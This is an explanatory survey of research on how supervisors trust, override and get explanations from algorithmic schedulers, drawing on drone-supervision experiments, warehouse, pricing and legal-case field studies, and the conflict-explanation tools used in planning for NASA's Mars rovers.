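Among students given the briefest explanation, those disappointed by their grade trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared when the explanation described the procedure, but returned when it also included the marks. With the briefest and the most detailed explanations, trust was also lower the further the grade fell below what the student had expected. When students saw the procedure without the marks, the size of the disappointment made no detectable difference to their trust.

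Kizilcec designed the study with a similar case from a large university class in mind. Students had complained that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They were satisfied when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people, or drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the grade they disliked.

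The three groups had only 30 to 39 students each. The gap closed in the middle row partly because disappointed students scored 0.70 higher than with the briefest explanation (3.72 compared with 3.02), and partly because the others scored 0.48 lower. Kizilcec tested the difference between disappointed and satisfied students within each row, but reports no separate test of the disappointed students' increase. The score also covered how well students understood the grading and whether they trusted their peers to mark fairly, so it doesn't measure only trust in the algorithm.

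Kizilcec assigned explanations at random but couldn't do the same with disappointment, and students who overrate their essays may differ from other students in ways that also affect trust. Since very few students received a better grade than they expected, the study also can't separate the effect of surprise from that of disappointment. A supervisor facing an unexpected plan, however, is often surprised without yet having a reason to be disappointed.

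### Mistakes that look easy to avoid

Trust depends on the kind of mistake as well as its consequences. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automation*, had people search for targets with an automated aid. For some participants the aid failed only on difficult trials, while for others it failed only on trials a person would find easy, or on both kinds. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, and their own performance suffered as a result.

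It is reasonable to expect a human colleague who fails at easy tasks to fail at harder ones, since somebody who can't add up is unlikely to be good at algebra. This works less well for software, which may do badly at tasks people find easy and well at tasks they find hard. In the two-drone example, sending the nearest drone to site 1 looks easy. A scheduler that passes over that drone seems to have failed at something a child could do, and the supervisor may then doubt its schedules for fifty tasks, which no person could work out by hand. However, the scheduler's choice in the example saved seven minutes, whereas the aid in the experiments had made actual mistakes.

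*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they know it is the better forecaster. In several experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how each student had actually done. Others saw a person's predictions, both sets or neither. Participants then chose whether to stake their earnings on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, including many who had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

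Clare's equations could explain this result. If people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and a person to be fallible, the same mistake falls further short of what they expected from the algorithm. But the equations also predict that people will lower their expectations with experience and forgive the algorithm. People made their choice here after one set of forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether that would happen.

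Surprise is a greater threat to trust in scheduling than in forecasting. A forecaster eventually learns the right answer and can see how far off each prediction was. A supervisor can usually compare a schedule only with the plan they had in mind, so they may see a difference as the scheduler's mistake even when the mistake is their own.

### Losing trust before there is any result

Clare's equations leave out this kind of surprise. The simulated supervisor's trust can fall only when the drones cover new ground more slowly than expected. A strange route has no effect on trust when it appears on the screen, and trust rises if the drones then search faster than expected.

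In the 48-person experiment, one participant wrote that their trust fell "every time I saw a path on the screen" that they had not expected. Another sometimes lost trust because the planner had not assigned the tasks they expected. A third complained that vehicles moved in directions that "didn't seem logical", and said they would have sent the vehicles to the unsearched west side of the map.

An earlier version of the simulation came closer to representing this. In that version, the planner seemed less capable when it left more tasks unassigned, which a supervisor can see in the plan itself. Clare simplified the model by tying perceived capability to the performance gap instead. The simulation still matched the area covered, the workload and the main kinds of intervention just as well, but it became worse at matching supervisors' attempts to force a particular task into the schedule and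 their changes to the planner's objective. A supervisor who thinks a plan has the wrong tasks might well do either. Clare then dropped both actions from the model because the earlier data gave no sign that they affected the area covered.

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) studied surprise more directly in *Explanations and trust*, using an urban search-and-rescue scenario to examine what happens when a robot does something its human partner did not expect. Earlier research on repairing trust had concentrated on apologies. *Explanations and trust* points out that an apology may be the wrong response to unexpected behaviour, because the behaviour may not be an error. If sending drone B to site 1 was a good plan, an apology would confirm the supervisor's mistaken belief that it was bad, whereas an explanation could correct that belief.

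In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) note that people increasingly tell robots what to achieve and let them choose the method, which makes unexpected behaviour more likely. They examined the effects of both the robot's transparency and the outcome of its actions. Considering both matters for schedulers because a supervisor can dislike how a plan works and still be pleased with what it achieves. In the two-drone example, the supervisor sees at once that drone A is heading for the farther site, but learns only later that the drones reached both sites within 6 minutes instead of 14.

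## What supervisors do when they disagree, and how often they are right

A supervisor who sees drone A heading for the farther site can reject the plan, but many systems offer milder ways to object. In the MIT drone experiments, the software showed each proposed schedule next to the current one, and the supervisor could choose either. The supervisor could also edit the proposal by dragging an unassigned task into it, to see whether the task would fit and what else would change. Clare reports that participants tried this with 17 per cent of proposed schedules at the start of a mission and with about a third after the first five minutes. A participant who thought the drones were neglecting part of the map could create a search task there, while the planner still chose which drone to send.

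Store managers can also object by changing when they order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with software that recommends when to reorder goods and how much to order. Managers repeatedly delayed recommended orders, and rushed to order when the software recommended nothing. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

Some managers work around the software. Amazon has been testing a system that recommends how many warehouse staff should work in each area. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* and a longer account in Chinese, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), both summarise a Business Insider report on the tests. According to the internal messages and documents behind that report, some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off, and people at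 some sites altered time records to hide extra hours. Amazon replied that the report's central premise was wrong, that the tests involved only a few American warehouses, and that these problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

### When an override pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the supervisor's plan really is better than the scheduler's, $G$ the gain from overriding if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. On average, overriding pays when

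$$pG > (1 - p)L, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

In the two-drone example, overriding the scheduler and sending drone A to site 1 saves 13 minutes if there is a storm in drone B's way and wastes 7 minutes if there isn't. The override therefore saves time on average if the chance of a storm is above 7/20, or 35 per cent. A supervisor who thinks the chance is 40 per cent should override, even though doing so will probably be a mistake. If the gain were 7 minutes and the loss 13, the supervisor would need to be at least 65 per cent sure of a storm.

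Overriding also takes time. If changing the plan delays the drones by 3 minutes whoever is right, the threshold in the example rises from 35 to 50 per cent. Checking the facts first may be better than either overriding or accepting the plan. At a 35 per cent chance of a storm, and with no delay for changing the plan, each option wastes about four and a half minutes on average, so a call to the weather office is worth making if it delays the drones by less than that.

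The share of overrides that turn out to be right doesn't settle whether people should override the schedule, because some overrides matter much more than others. A dispatcher may save the depot money despite being wrong six times out of ten, or lose it a contract despite usually being right. The most useful studies measure what the overrides gained or lost.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that this slowed packing.

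Some workers departed from the instructions because they had information the software lacked. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), which reviews research on why people follow algorithms only part of the time, explains that Alibaba's algorithm did not account for whether items could be folded or squashed. Workers could therefore fit some orders into smaller boxes than the software had selected. Sun and colleagues call these departures "information deviations".

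Other departures happened because the order was hard to pack. An order with many items, or with awkward shapes, may fit the chosen box only if the worker arranges everything exactly as instructed. Workers who couldn't do this, or didn't want to, could switch to a larger box. Sun and colleagues call these "complexity deviations". The larger box may have saved effort, but it used more material, and workers had already lost some time before giving up on the smaller one.

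The researchers changed the instructions instead of trying to make workers more obedient. They used machine learning to predict which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those orders from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Among the targeted orders, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and cut average packing time by 4.5 per cent.

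The time saving is large for such a small drop in switching. If it came entirely from the 5.7 per cent of targeted packages that workers no longer switched, each avoided switch would have saved almost 80 per cent of the average packing time. The roomier boxes probably also helped workers who would have used the smaller ones anyway. If so, the original algorithm slowed packing even when workers followed it, because its objective included the space in the box but not the effort of filling it.

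Miller reports that the savings from fewer delays outweighed the extra cost of larger boxes, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, though that projection predates the study's publication. The new algorithm dealt only with switches to larger boxes. It did not account for items that fold, such as jumpers, so Alibaba still needed workers to override the software when they saw that a smaller box would do.

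### Drone supervisors compared with the planner alone

To find out how much human supervisors contributed, Clare ran one mission with an "obedient" supervisor, who accepted every plan and created no search tasks, but otherwise did the usual job. Clare compared it with the 60 missions flown by the 30 participants in the earlier experiment, and also sorted those missions into groups by how much of the area the drones had covered:

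| | Search tasks created per two minutes | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient supervisor (1 mission) | 0 | 56.2% |
| Weakest group (26 missions) | 2.38 | about 50% (estimate) |
| All participants (60 missions) | 2.90 | 61.7% |
| Best group (11 missions) | 4.42 | 76.6% |

The estimate for the weakest group comes from Clare's simulation. If drones search at a constant speed of $v$ cells per second, but spend more and more of their time on ground they have already covered, the share of the 4,150 cells they have searched after $t$ seconds is

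$$1 - e^{-vt/4150}.$$

Clare found that a speed of 2.4 cells per second best fitted the weakest group, compared with 2.9 for the planner alone. At 2.4 cells per second, a 1,200-second mission covers about 50 per cent of the area. These participants would apparently have covered more ground if they had accepted everything the planner proposed.

The best group's figure overstates how well human supervisors did, because Clare picked those missions for their high coverage. In any set of 60 missions, some will go well partly by luck. The average is a fairer comparison, but its lead of 5.5 percentage points over a single obedient mission is weak evidence, because another obedient mission might have come out several points higher or lower. Coverage was also only one of the participants' goals. When Clare ranked missions by targets found instead, there were no significant differences between what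 supervisors did in the best missions and what they did in the worst.

Supervisors in the best group created a search task about every 27 seconds. They also asked for new plans more often and spent less time examining each one, but were not significantly busier overall. Creating search tasks probably helped because it made up for the planner's short-sightedness.

The number of search tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. Clare's simulation assumes that supervisors who create fewer than 2.5 tasks every two minutes make the drones search more slowly than the planner would alone. But the obedient supervisor created none and still did better than the weakest group. If the weakest group really did worse than the planner, the likely reasons are where they put their search tasks or how else they changed the plans.

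The best group was also less satisfied with the planner's schedules than the weakest group (p = 0.007). Across all the missions, people who were less satisfied created more search tasks. Clare, again using satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, suggests that the best supervisors recognised the planner's limits sooner and guided it accordingly. However, participants rated the schedules after each mission, so spending 20 minutes correcting the planner may have made them less satisfied by showing them more of its faults.

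### Ignoring prompts to replan

Rapid replanning can overload the supervisor and make the whole system perform worse. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, which tested people on the same kind of drone mission with three rates of replanning. People who ignored the planner's prompts to consider a new plan and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Participants with video game experience tended to work with the planner's prompts and got better results.

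In Clare's later data, however, the supervisors who replanned more often covered more ground. The reason for replanning may explain the difference. In the later experiment, the software prompted people when it had found a clearly better plan, rather than at set intervals. It also encouraged them to replan after creating a search task, because no drone would carry out the task until it was in the schedule. Many of the best group's replans therefore used new information. Replanning without new information is less useful and still takes the supervisor's time. Clare adds that some planning systems that spread their calculations across the vehicles need time to settle after each change.

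People also differ in how often they want to be prompted. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, participants could change the rate of the prompts, and most did. They tended to settle on particular intervals regardless of the rate they started with.

### Prices and spare parts

Companies can measure the value of overrides more directly by blocking some of them at random. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, did this with its prices. An algorithm sets the discount on each product, but managers who specialise in one type of clothing can lower the price further. They may have noticed a trend that hasn't yet appeared in the sales data, and they can exceed limits that prevent the algorithm from making sudden changes. However, they set the same discount in every country, although demand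 differs between countries.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked managers' proposed prices by comparing their predicted profit margins with those of the algorithm's prices. Their first experiment used only the lower-ranked half of the proposals, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, they blocked the proposals for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. Blocking them cut revenue from these products by 60 per cent but raised profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase is so large partly because profit was low to start with. When the researchers split these products into two groups by rank, one group would have lost money on average under the managers' prices.

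A second experiment, with 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked all the managers' proposals for randomly chosen products. Among products that the managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the higher-ranked proposals reduced profit, while blocking the lower-ranked ones seemed to increase it, though not significantly this time. Zalando could therefore have used a forecast it already had to keep many of the useful overrides and stop many of the harmful ones.

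Whether the managers were right overall depends on Zalando's goals. They brought in a good deal of extra revenue without clearly reducing profit, which is a success if the company wanted to grow but pointless if it cared only about profit.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports another field experiment, at a chain of spare-parts shops. Profits were on average 4.92 per cent higher when merchants could adjust the forecasts that went into the stock-ordering algorithm than when the company relied on the automation alone. The merchants changed the demand forecasts, and the algorithm still calculated the orders. Similarly, a dispatcher can add a storm to the scheduler's map and leave the software to work out how it affects all the other vehicles. Better forecasts did not always lead to higher profits, so a company that judges such changes only by their accuracy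 may keep the wrong ones.

### Assigning legal cases in Peru

Prices and stock orders resemble schedules only loosely, because a manager can usually change one price without changing the others. An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency is closer to scheduling. The agency has to complete cases against polluters before legal deadlines, and team leaders had traditionally decided which analyst took which case. In 2023, the agency developed an algorithm to assign cases instead. It assigned them so that analysts could complete as many as possible, given how long each stage of a case should take and how much work each analyst could do, and it also evened out the workload.

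Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared the two methods on 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen group and had managers share out those cases as they saw fit. By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44 per cent of the cases managers assigned and 38 per cent of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated the gap at 5 percentage points. They found no sign that either method led to better legal work.

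The evidence for a difference is moderate. The 5-point estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimate without those allowances is not significant. A separate test reshuffled the analysts between groups 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap, and gave a p-value of 0.07. The algorithm was also handling some of the analysts, so the managers had fewer than usual to think about and may have done a better job.

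Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they knew their staff. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case, but in the algorithm's group the difference was only 3 points and not significant. The algorithm's disadvantage also seemed to come mostly from complex cases, although another analysis found no significant difference between complex and simple cases.

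Managers may well have known things that were not in any database, such as who wrote clearly or coped well under pressure. But the agency's records did include each analyst's years of experience, and the algorithm did not use them. It even drew up lists for 34 people the agency had not yet hired. A better algorithm might itself have matched cases to analysts' experience, so the result is partly evidence against this particular scheduler.

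The experiment also tested a milder use of the software, showing analysts a suggested completion date for some of their cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish those cases on time. The benefit seemed greater when managers had assigned the cases, but the difference was not significant.

We can't tell from this how well managers would override such an algorithm, because they never saw its lists for the analysts they were assigning. If they had, they might have kept the even workloads and moved only the complex cases, or spent their time on changes that made no difference.

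### Good and bad reasons to override

The helpful overrides mostly came from knowing something specific that the software had left out. A packer could see that a jumper would fold, and a supervisor could see that the drones had not covered the west of the map. That kind of knowledge is a good reason to think that $p$ is high. A plan's looking odd is a weaker reason, since good plans can look odd too.

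In the store-ordering experiment, managers departed from the software's advice most when that advice was most accurate. They followed it more readily when it was least accurate, which is when their own judgement would have been most valuable. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* calls this the "compliance trap". The suggested explanation is that managers accept help when demand is hard to forecast but rely on themselves when the decision looks easy. The software also forecasts better in the easy cases, so overriding it then is least likely to help.

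How often an override is right also depends on who makes it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 per cent did at least as well. Most judges' overrides were no better than random decisions. Bail decisions are quite unlike schedules, so the 90 per cent figure may not carry over, but the drone data also show wide differences between supervisors, which a rule that lets everybody or nobody override would ignore.

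### Overrides are poor evidence about trust

A company's override rate measures how much people rely on the algorithm, and they override it for many reasons besides distrust. An Alibaba packer who takes a larger box may have no opinion of the algorithm and just want to finish the order. At Amazon, according to IT之家, some managers wanted extra people to keep up their own area's output. Such a manager might override a plan even while believing it is best for the whole warehouse.

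Distrust causes some overrides. In interviews at Zalando, Huelden and colleagues confirmed that managers sometimes doubted the algorithm's prices because they could not see how it set them. The experiments measured how the managers' changes affected sales and profit, but not how many of the changes came from such doubts. A rejection also does not show that the person had a better plan in mind, since air traffic controllers in one experiment rejected some of their own earlier solutions when these were presented as a computer's advice.

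The override rate can also fall without any change in trust. Alibaba's packers switched boxes less often once the software gave them roomier ones, whatever they thought of the software. The Amazon documents describe a plan to enforce the staffing recommendations. Full enforcement would bring the override rate close to zero even if every manager thought the software was wrong. The documents justify the plan on the grounds that nobody can measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers keep changing its decisions, but Amazon could measure it by blocking a random sample of the changes, as Zalando did.

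## Explaining why a task was left out of the schedule

Sometimes the plan a supervisor wants is impossible, even with an override. Suppose drone B can fly for at most 12 minutes. The supervisor still expects drone A to go to site 1 because it is the nearest drone. Drone B would then have to visit site 2, but getting there takes it 14 minutes, so site 2 would be left out. A supervisor who doesn't know about B's limit may conclude that the scheduler failed to find an obvious plan.

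A good explanation here is a short list of the requirements that clash. A minimal conflict set is a group of requirements that cannot all hold, although dropping any one of them removes the conflict. In this case it has four members:

| Requirement | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| Drone A goes to site 1 | A goes to site 2 and B to site 1, as the scheduler proposed |
| Some drone visits site 2 | A visits site 1 and site 2 waits for another day |
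| Each drone visits at most one site | A visits both sites |
| Drone B flies for at most 12 minutes | B visits site 2, if the limit rises to 14 |

The smallest change that would make the supervisor's plan work is to give B two more minutes. That is impossible if 12 minutes is all the battery can provide, but if somebody chose that limit as a safety margin, the supervisor can ask whether 14 minutes would be acceptable.

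### How QuickXplain finds a conflict

A real scheduler may have thousands of requirements, most of them irrelevant to any particular conflict. The simplest way to find a minimal conflict set is to remove one requirement at a time and put it back only if the rest no longer conflict. This takes one check per requirement, and each check may require solving a scheduling problem. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm usually needs far fewer checks on a long list because it can discard many requirements at once.

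It starts with an ordered list of requirements that cannot all hold:

1. Split the list into two halves.
2. Keep the whole first half, and find a minimal group from the second half that conflicts with it. If the first half is already contradictory, this group is empty.
3. Discard the rest of the second half. Find a minimal group from the first half that conflicts with what remains.
4. Combine the two groups.

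Steps 2 and 3 pose the same kind of problem for a shorter list, so the algorithm keeps halving the list until it is testing single requirements.

We can try this on the drones by adding two harmless requirements, that A can fly for at most 30 minutes and that some drone must visit site 1. The first half of the list contains the two flying limits and the rule of one site per drone. The second half contains the requirements to visit sites 1 and 2 and the supervisor's wish to send A to site 1.

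The algorithm keeps the first half and discards the requirement to visit site 1, because A is going there anyway. It keeps the other two because removing either one would end the conflict. It then discards A's 30-minute limit from the first half, because the conflict remains without it. B's limit and the one-site rule have to stay. This leaves the four requirements in the table.

With only six requirements, QuickXplain is actually slower, taking 11 checks where removing them one at a time takes seven. Its advantage appears with longer lists. To find a conflict of $k$ requirements among $n$, it needs at most about

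$$2k \log_2\left(\frac{n}{k}\right) + 2k$$

checks. For a conflict of four among 1,000 requirements, that is about 72 checks instead of 1,000. If the list contains several conflicts, QuickXplain favours requirements near the top, so a designer can put the ones supervisors care about most there.

### Asking for reasons and asking for changes

One conflict set may not tell the supervisor enough. Suppose a drone must also reach site 2 within 10 minutes. There are now two minimal conflicts, one involving B's 12-minute limit and the other the new deadline. An explanation that mentions only the flying limit is correct, but a supervisor who gives B a bigger battery will still have an impossible plan. The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so software can't always list them all.

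*A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems* (Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh, 2023) treats "why?" and "how?" as different questions. To answer "Why can't A go to site 1?", the software adds A's visit to site 1 to the requirements and looks for a minimal conflict, which is a set of requirements that can't all be met but could be if any one were dropped. It then reports the requirements that conflict with the visit. One such conflict is enough to prove that the visit is impossible.

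Answering "How could A go to site 1?" requires a minimal correction set, which is a group of requirements whose removal makes the request possible, with none removed unnecessarily. Removing them must resolve every conflict. Relaxing both B's limit and the deadline would work, and so would giving up the visit to site 2. In the framework's tests, "how" questions generally took longer to answer than "why" questions.

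The software answers the question as somebody encoded it, which may not be quite what the person asked. In the framework's main example, an employee called Thanos wants only morning or afternoon shifts. On Tuesday, Rose has the morning shift and Vicky has the afternoon one. The framework treats either fact as a sufficient explanation and chooses Rose's shift, because Thanos is allowed to see Rose's constraints but not Vicky's. Rose's shift doesn't explain why he couldn't have the afternoon, though. His question was encoded as why he did not get both shifts, when he would have been happy with either.

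Vasileiou and colleagues also asked 60 people to imagine that a scheduler had refused their request for particular shifts. Participants chose between an explanation that revealed a colleague's name and private constraint, and one that cited only a rule everybody knew. About 83 per cent preferred the public rule, but only 54 per cent of those were satisfied with it. The researchers didn't ask about trust or include a comparison group that received no explanation.

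### Crosscheck and the Perseverance rover

The main example of this kind of explanation in daily use comes from NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021. Scientists and engineers give the rover's planners a list of activities, such as taking photographs or drilling a rock, with constraints on each. Copilot, a scheduler on Earth, fits these activities into the Martian day, or sol. It also decides when the rover must warm its motors and when it should sleep, since its battery charges only during sleep. Copilot's role was limited in the first year or so. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as adding sleep and heating to plans whose activities already had fixed times.

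Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves or removes one it has already placed. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that the team wanted Copilot to work like the scheduler that would later run on the rover. The rover's computer is thousands of times slower than a laptop at scheduling, so its scheduler has no time to revisit earlier decisions.

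For each activity, Copilot calculates when each constraint would allow it and looks for times that satisfy them all. It then checks whether the battery, heaters and sleep periods can support the activity at one of those times. If they can't, Copilot leaves the activity out, and planners can use a tool called Crosscheck to see why.

Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the placement order at which the activity no longer fits. If the activity was fortieth, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with it in about twentieth place. If it fits there, Crosscheck tries about thirtieth, and if it doesn't, about tenth. Five or six runs are enough to find the point. An activity that depends on another would fail if Crosscheck tried it too early, so Crosscheck ignores the dependency until the trial includes the higher-priority activities that could satisfy it.

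Next, Crosscheck looks for constraints that have no permitted time in common. It tests single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops at the first size that produces a conflict. This stage has seven types of constraint, so there are at most 127 combinations. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that QuickXplain is more efficient, but the calculation takes so little of Crosscheck's time that the difference doesn't matter. In realistic plans, no conflict had involved more than three constraints. Crosscheck can report several conflicts of the same size, but it may not find a larger one until the planner has fixed the smaller ones.

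The planner then changes the constraint that is easiest to change:

| What blocked the activity | What a planner can do |
|---|---|
| Its permitted start times clash with a radio session | Widen the start times, since the radio rules are harder to change |
| It must follow an activity that happens too late | Change the constraints on the earlier activity, or allow a later start |
| The drill must be stowed, and nothing earlier stows it | Add an activity that stows the drill |
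| The battery would run too low | Move an activity that uses a lot of energy to later in the sol |
| A heater would have to run outside its permitted hours | Change the activity's start times |

Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen moment, with the largest users first. In one example, warming the drive motors had used about 836,000 watt-seconds and warming the arm about 583,000, while the next item had used only 69,000. A planner might not think of this heating, because Copilot adds it automatically. The list can be misleading because it includes energy used before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused a later shortage.

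### When the placement order is to blame

Suppose a scheduler that works like Copilot gives site 1 priority and sends drone A there. It then can't serve site 2, because A is busy and B can't stay in the air for 14 minutes. Both reasons are true, but the scheduler could have served both sites by sending B to site 1 and A to site 2. The requirements to visit both sites within the flying limits conflict only with the earlier decision to send A to site 1, not with each other. A supervisor who doesn't realise this may ask for a bigger battery when swapping the drones would have been enough.

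Copilot reduces the problem by adjusting its priorities, typically moving failed activities up the order and trying again. Crosscheck also shows planners the partly built schedule at the point of failure. But Agrawal and colleagues note that planners need some knowledge of how Copilot works, including its placement order, to understand the whole display.

Planners for the earlier Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had a related problem. They used a system called MAPGEN, which kept the plan consistent as they added and moved activities. When an activity wouldn't fit, MAPGEN could extract a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but this set might contain hundreds of them. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, developed a way to shorten it. Their software labels each constraint by its source, such as the scientists or the planner, and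 merges chains of small steps from the same source. In one example from the mission, using a simplified model of the rover's activities reduced a conflict from 49 constraints to 30, and merging reduced it to nine.

The person using MAPGEN in that example wanted to add a long measurement with a spectrometer, an instrument for analysing rocks. It had to come before a second long measurement, which had to come before work with another instrument. MAPGEN had scheduled that work to start before a radio session, because the two could not overlap. The sequence needed 61,239 seconds, or about 17 hours, but the radio session began 44,874 seconds into the plan, about four and a half hours too early.

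MAPGEN had chosen to start the other instrument before the radio session, although nobody had asked for that order, and its display didn't show the choice. Bresina and Morris therefore made the explanation spell out such choices and only summarise the scientists' existing constraints, which the user could be expected to know. Their software also recommended fixing the plan by taking out the other instrument's work, inserting the new measurement, and then putting the work back. MAPGEN moved the work to after the radio session, and everything fitted.

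This is a better answer than asking scientists to give something up, though the recommended steps don't always work. A change may cause another conflict, or the planner may fail to find a plan that exists. Bresina and Morris built the feature into a stand-alone version of MAPGEN but did not test it in a user study. They wanted to, but there were very few users, who were busy running the rovers.

### Evidence from the rover's operations

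Crosscheck has had much more practical use. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes it as part of the ground system soon after landing. Planners had tried it in weekly sessions during development, and Agrawal and colleagues report that the short notes on a failed activity were usually enough for them to see what to change. They also report positive feedback, but give no count of successes and no comparison with planners working without the tool.

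In October 2023, the team began using the scheduler on the rover itself, known as the Onboard Planner. Activities on the earlier Curiosity rover had taken 28 per cent less time than predicted on average, and the new planner can use such savings by starting the next activity early or sending the rover to sleep. By 25 September 2025, it had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, and no fault had forced the team back to the old method of fixed start times. The rover was still exploring in February 2026, as Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge*. (The AI behind JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) chose a driving route, which is a different job from scheduling activities.)

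The rover recalculates its schedule about 16 times per sol on average, using its actual temperatures and battery charge, so it may drop an activity that fit in the schedule made on Earth. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists Crosscheck among the tools for finding such failures before the plan leaves Earth. If the rover still drops an activity on Mars, engineers can rerun its scheduling code under the same conditions and trace each step, as *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes.

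The team has also tried to prevent failures so that no explanation is needed. For example, when an activity's start time has little flexibility, the time needed to warm a motor can delay the activity past its latest permitted start. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, considered it a "nightmare" to train the whole operations team to handle this consistently. The ground software now adds extra heating automatically in such cases. When the same failure keeps recurring, preventing it seems better than explaining it clearly.

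Staff seem to have come to trust the planner, but nobody has published a measurement of that trust or of Crosscheck's effect on it. Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning trust was often harder than developing the software. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, attributes the trust to operators' growing familiarity with constraints, checks on the ground software, and the time and energy the planner saved. More than 150 staff had also taken part in training, and at first the planner had to keep activities in their original order. Any of these could have mattered more than Crosscheck. Reich and Chien treat the small number of faults as proof that the operators' trust was justified, but the fault count is evidence of the planner's reliability, not of how much people trusted it.

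Some of the operators' surprises were about activities that were in the schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that experienced operators may expect the rover to choose start times that reduce heating or time awake, when it usually starts each activity as early as they have allowed. No constraint has blocked the activity, so Crosscheck has no conflict to report. There would also be no conflict to report in the drone example if B could fly for 15 minutes. Sending A to site 1 would then be possible, but it would take 18 minutes of flying instead of 11. To explain why the scheduler rejected that plan, the software would have to compare it with the plan the scheduler chose.

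## Answering why this plan was chosen over the expected one

A supervisor who asks "Why is B going to site 1, and not A?" needs a contrastive explanation, which compares the scheduler's plan with a plan that sends A there, as the supervisor expected. If both drones have enough battery for either trip, the expected plan is possible, but it takes 18 minutes of flying instead of 11.

Software can produce such an explanation in four steps:

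1. Turn the question into a constraint, in this case that drone A must visit site 1.
2. Add this constraint to the original problem.
3. Solve the problem again.
4. Report how the new plan differs from the old one.

For the two drones, the new plan reaches site 1 two minutes sooner and site 2 nine minutes later. In general, if the scheduler is minimising $J$, $x^*$ is its plan, and $x_q$ is the best plan that also meets the question's constraint, the price of the supervisor's request is

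$$\Delta = J(x_q) - J(x^*)$$

which is 7 minutes here. The two separate differences are more useful than the total, because a supervisor who cares much more about site 1 may think that gaining 2 minutes there is worth losing 9 at site 2.

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) listed questions that planning software should be able to answer. They noted that "Why did you do that?" often means "I would have done something else", and they dismissed replies like "because it got me closer to the goal" as stating the obvious. They thought it was usually enough to show that the plan is no worse than one containing the action the user expected.

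In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings to see how often they would ask contrastive questions, about why a plan does one thing rather than another. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions, and the researchers classed about 90 per cent of the 168 as contrastive. That figure may overstate how often people have a rival plan in mind, because in the largest group, with 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan at all, and the only alternative was to leave it out.

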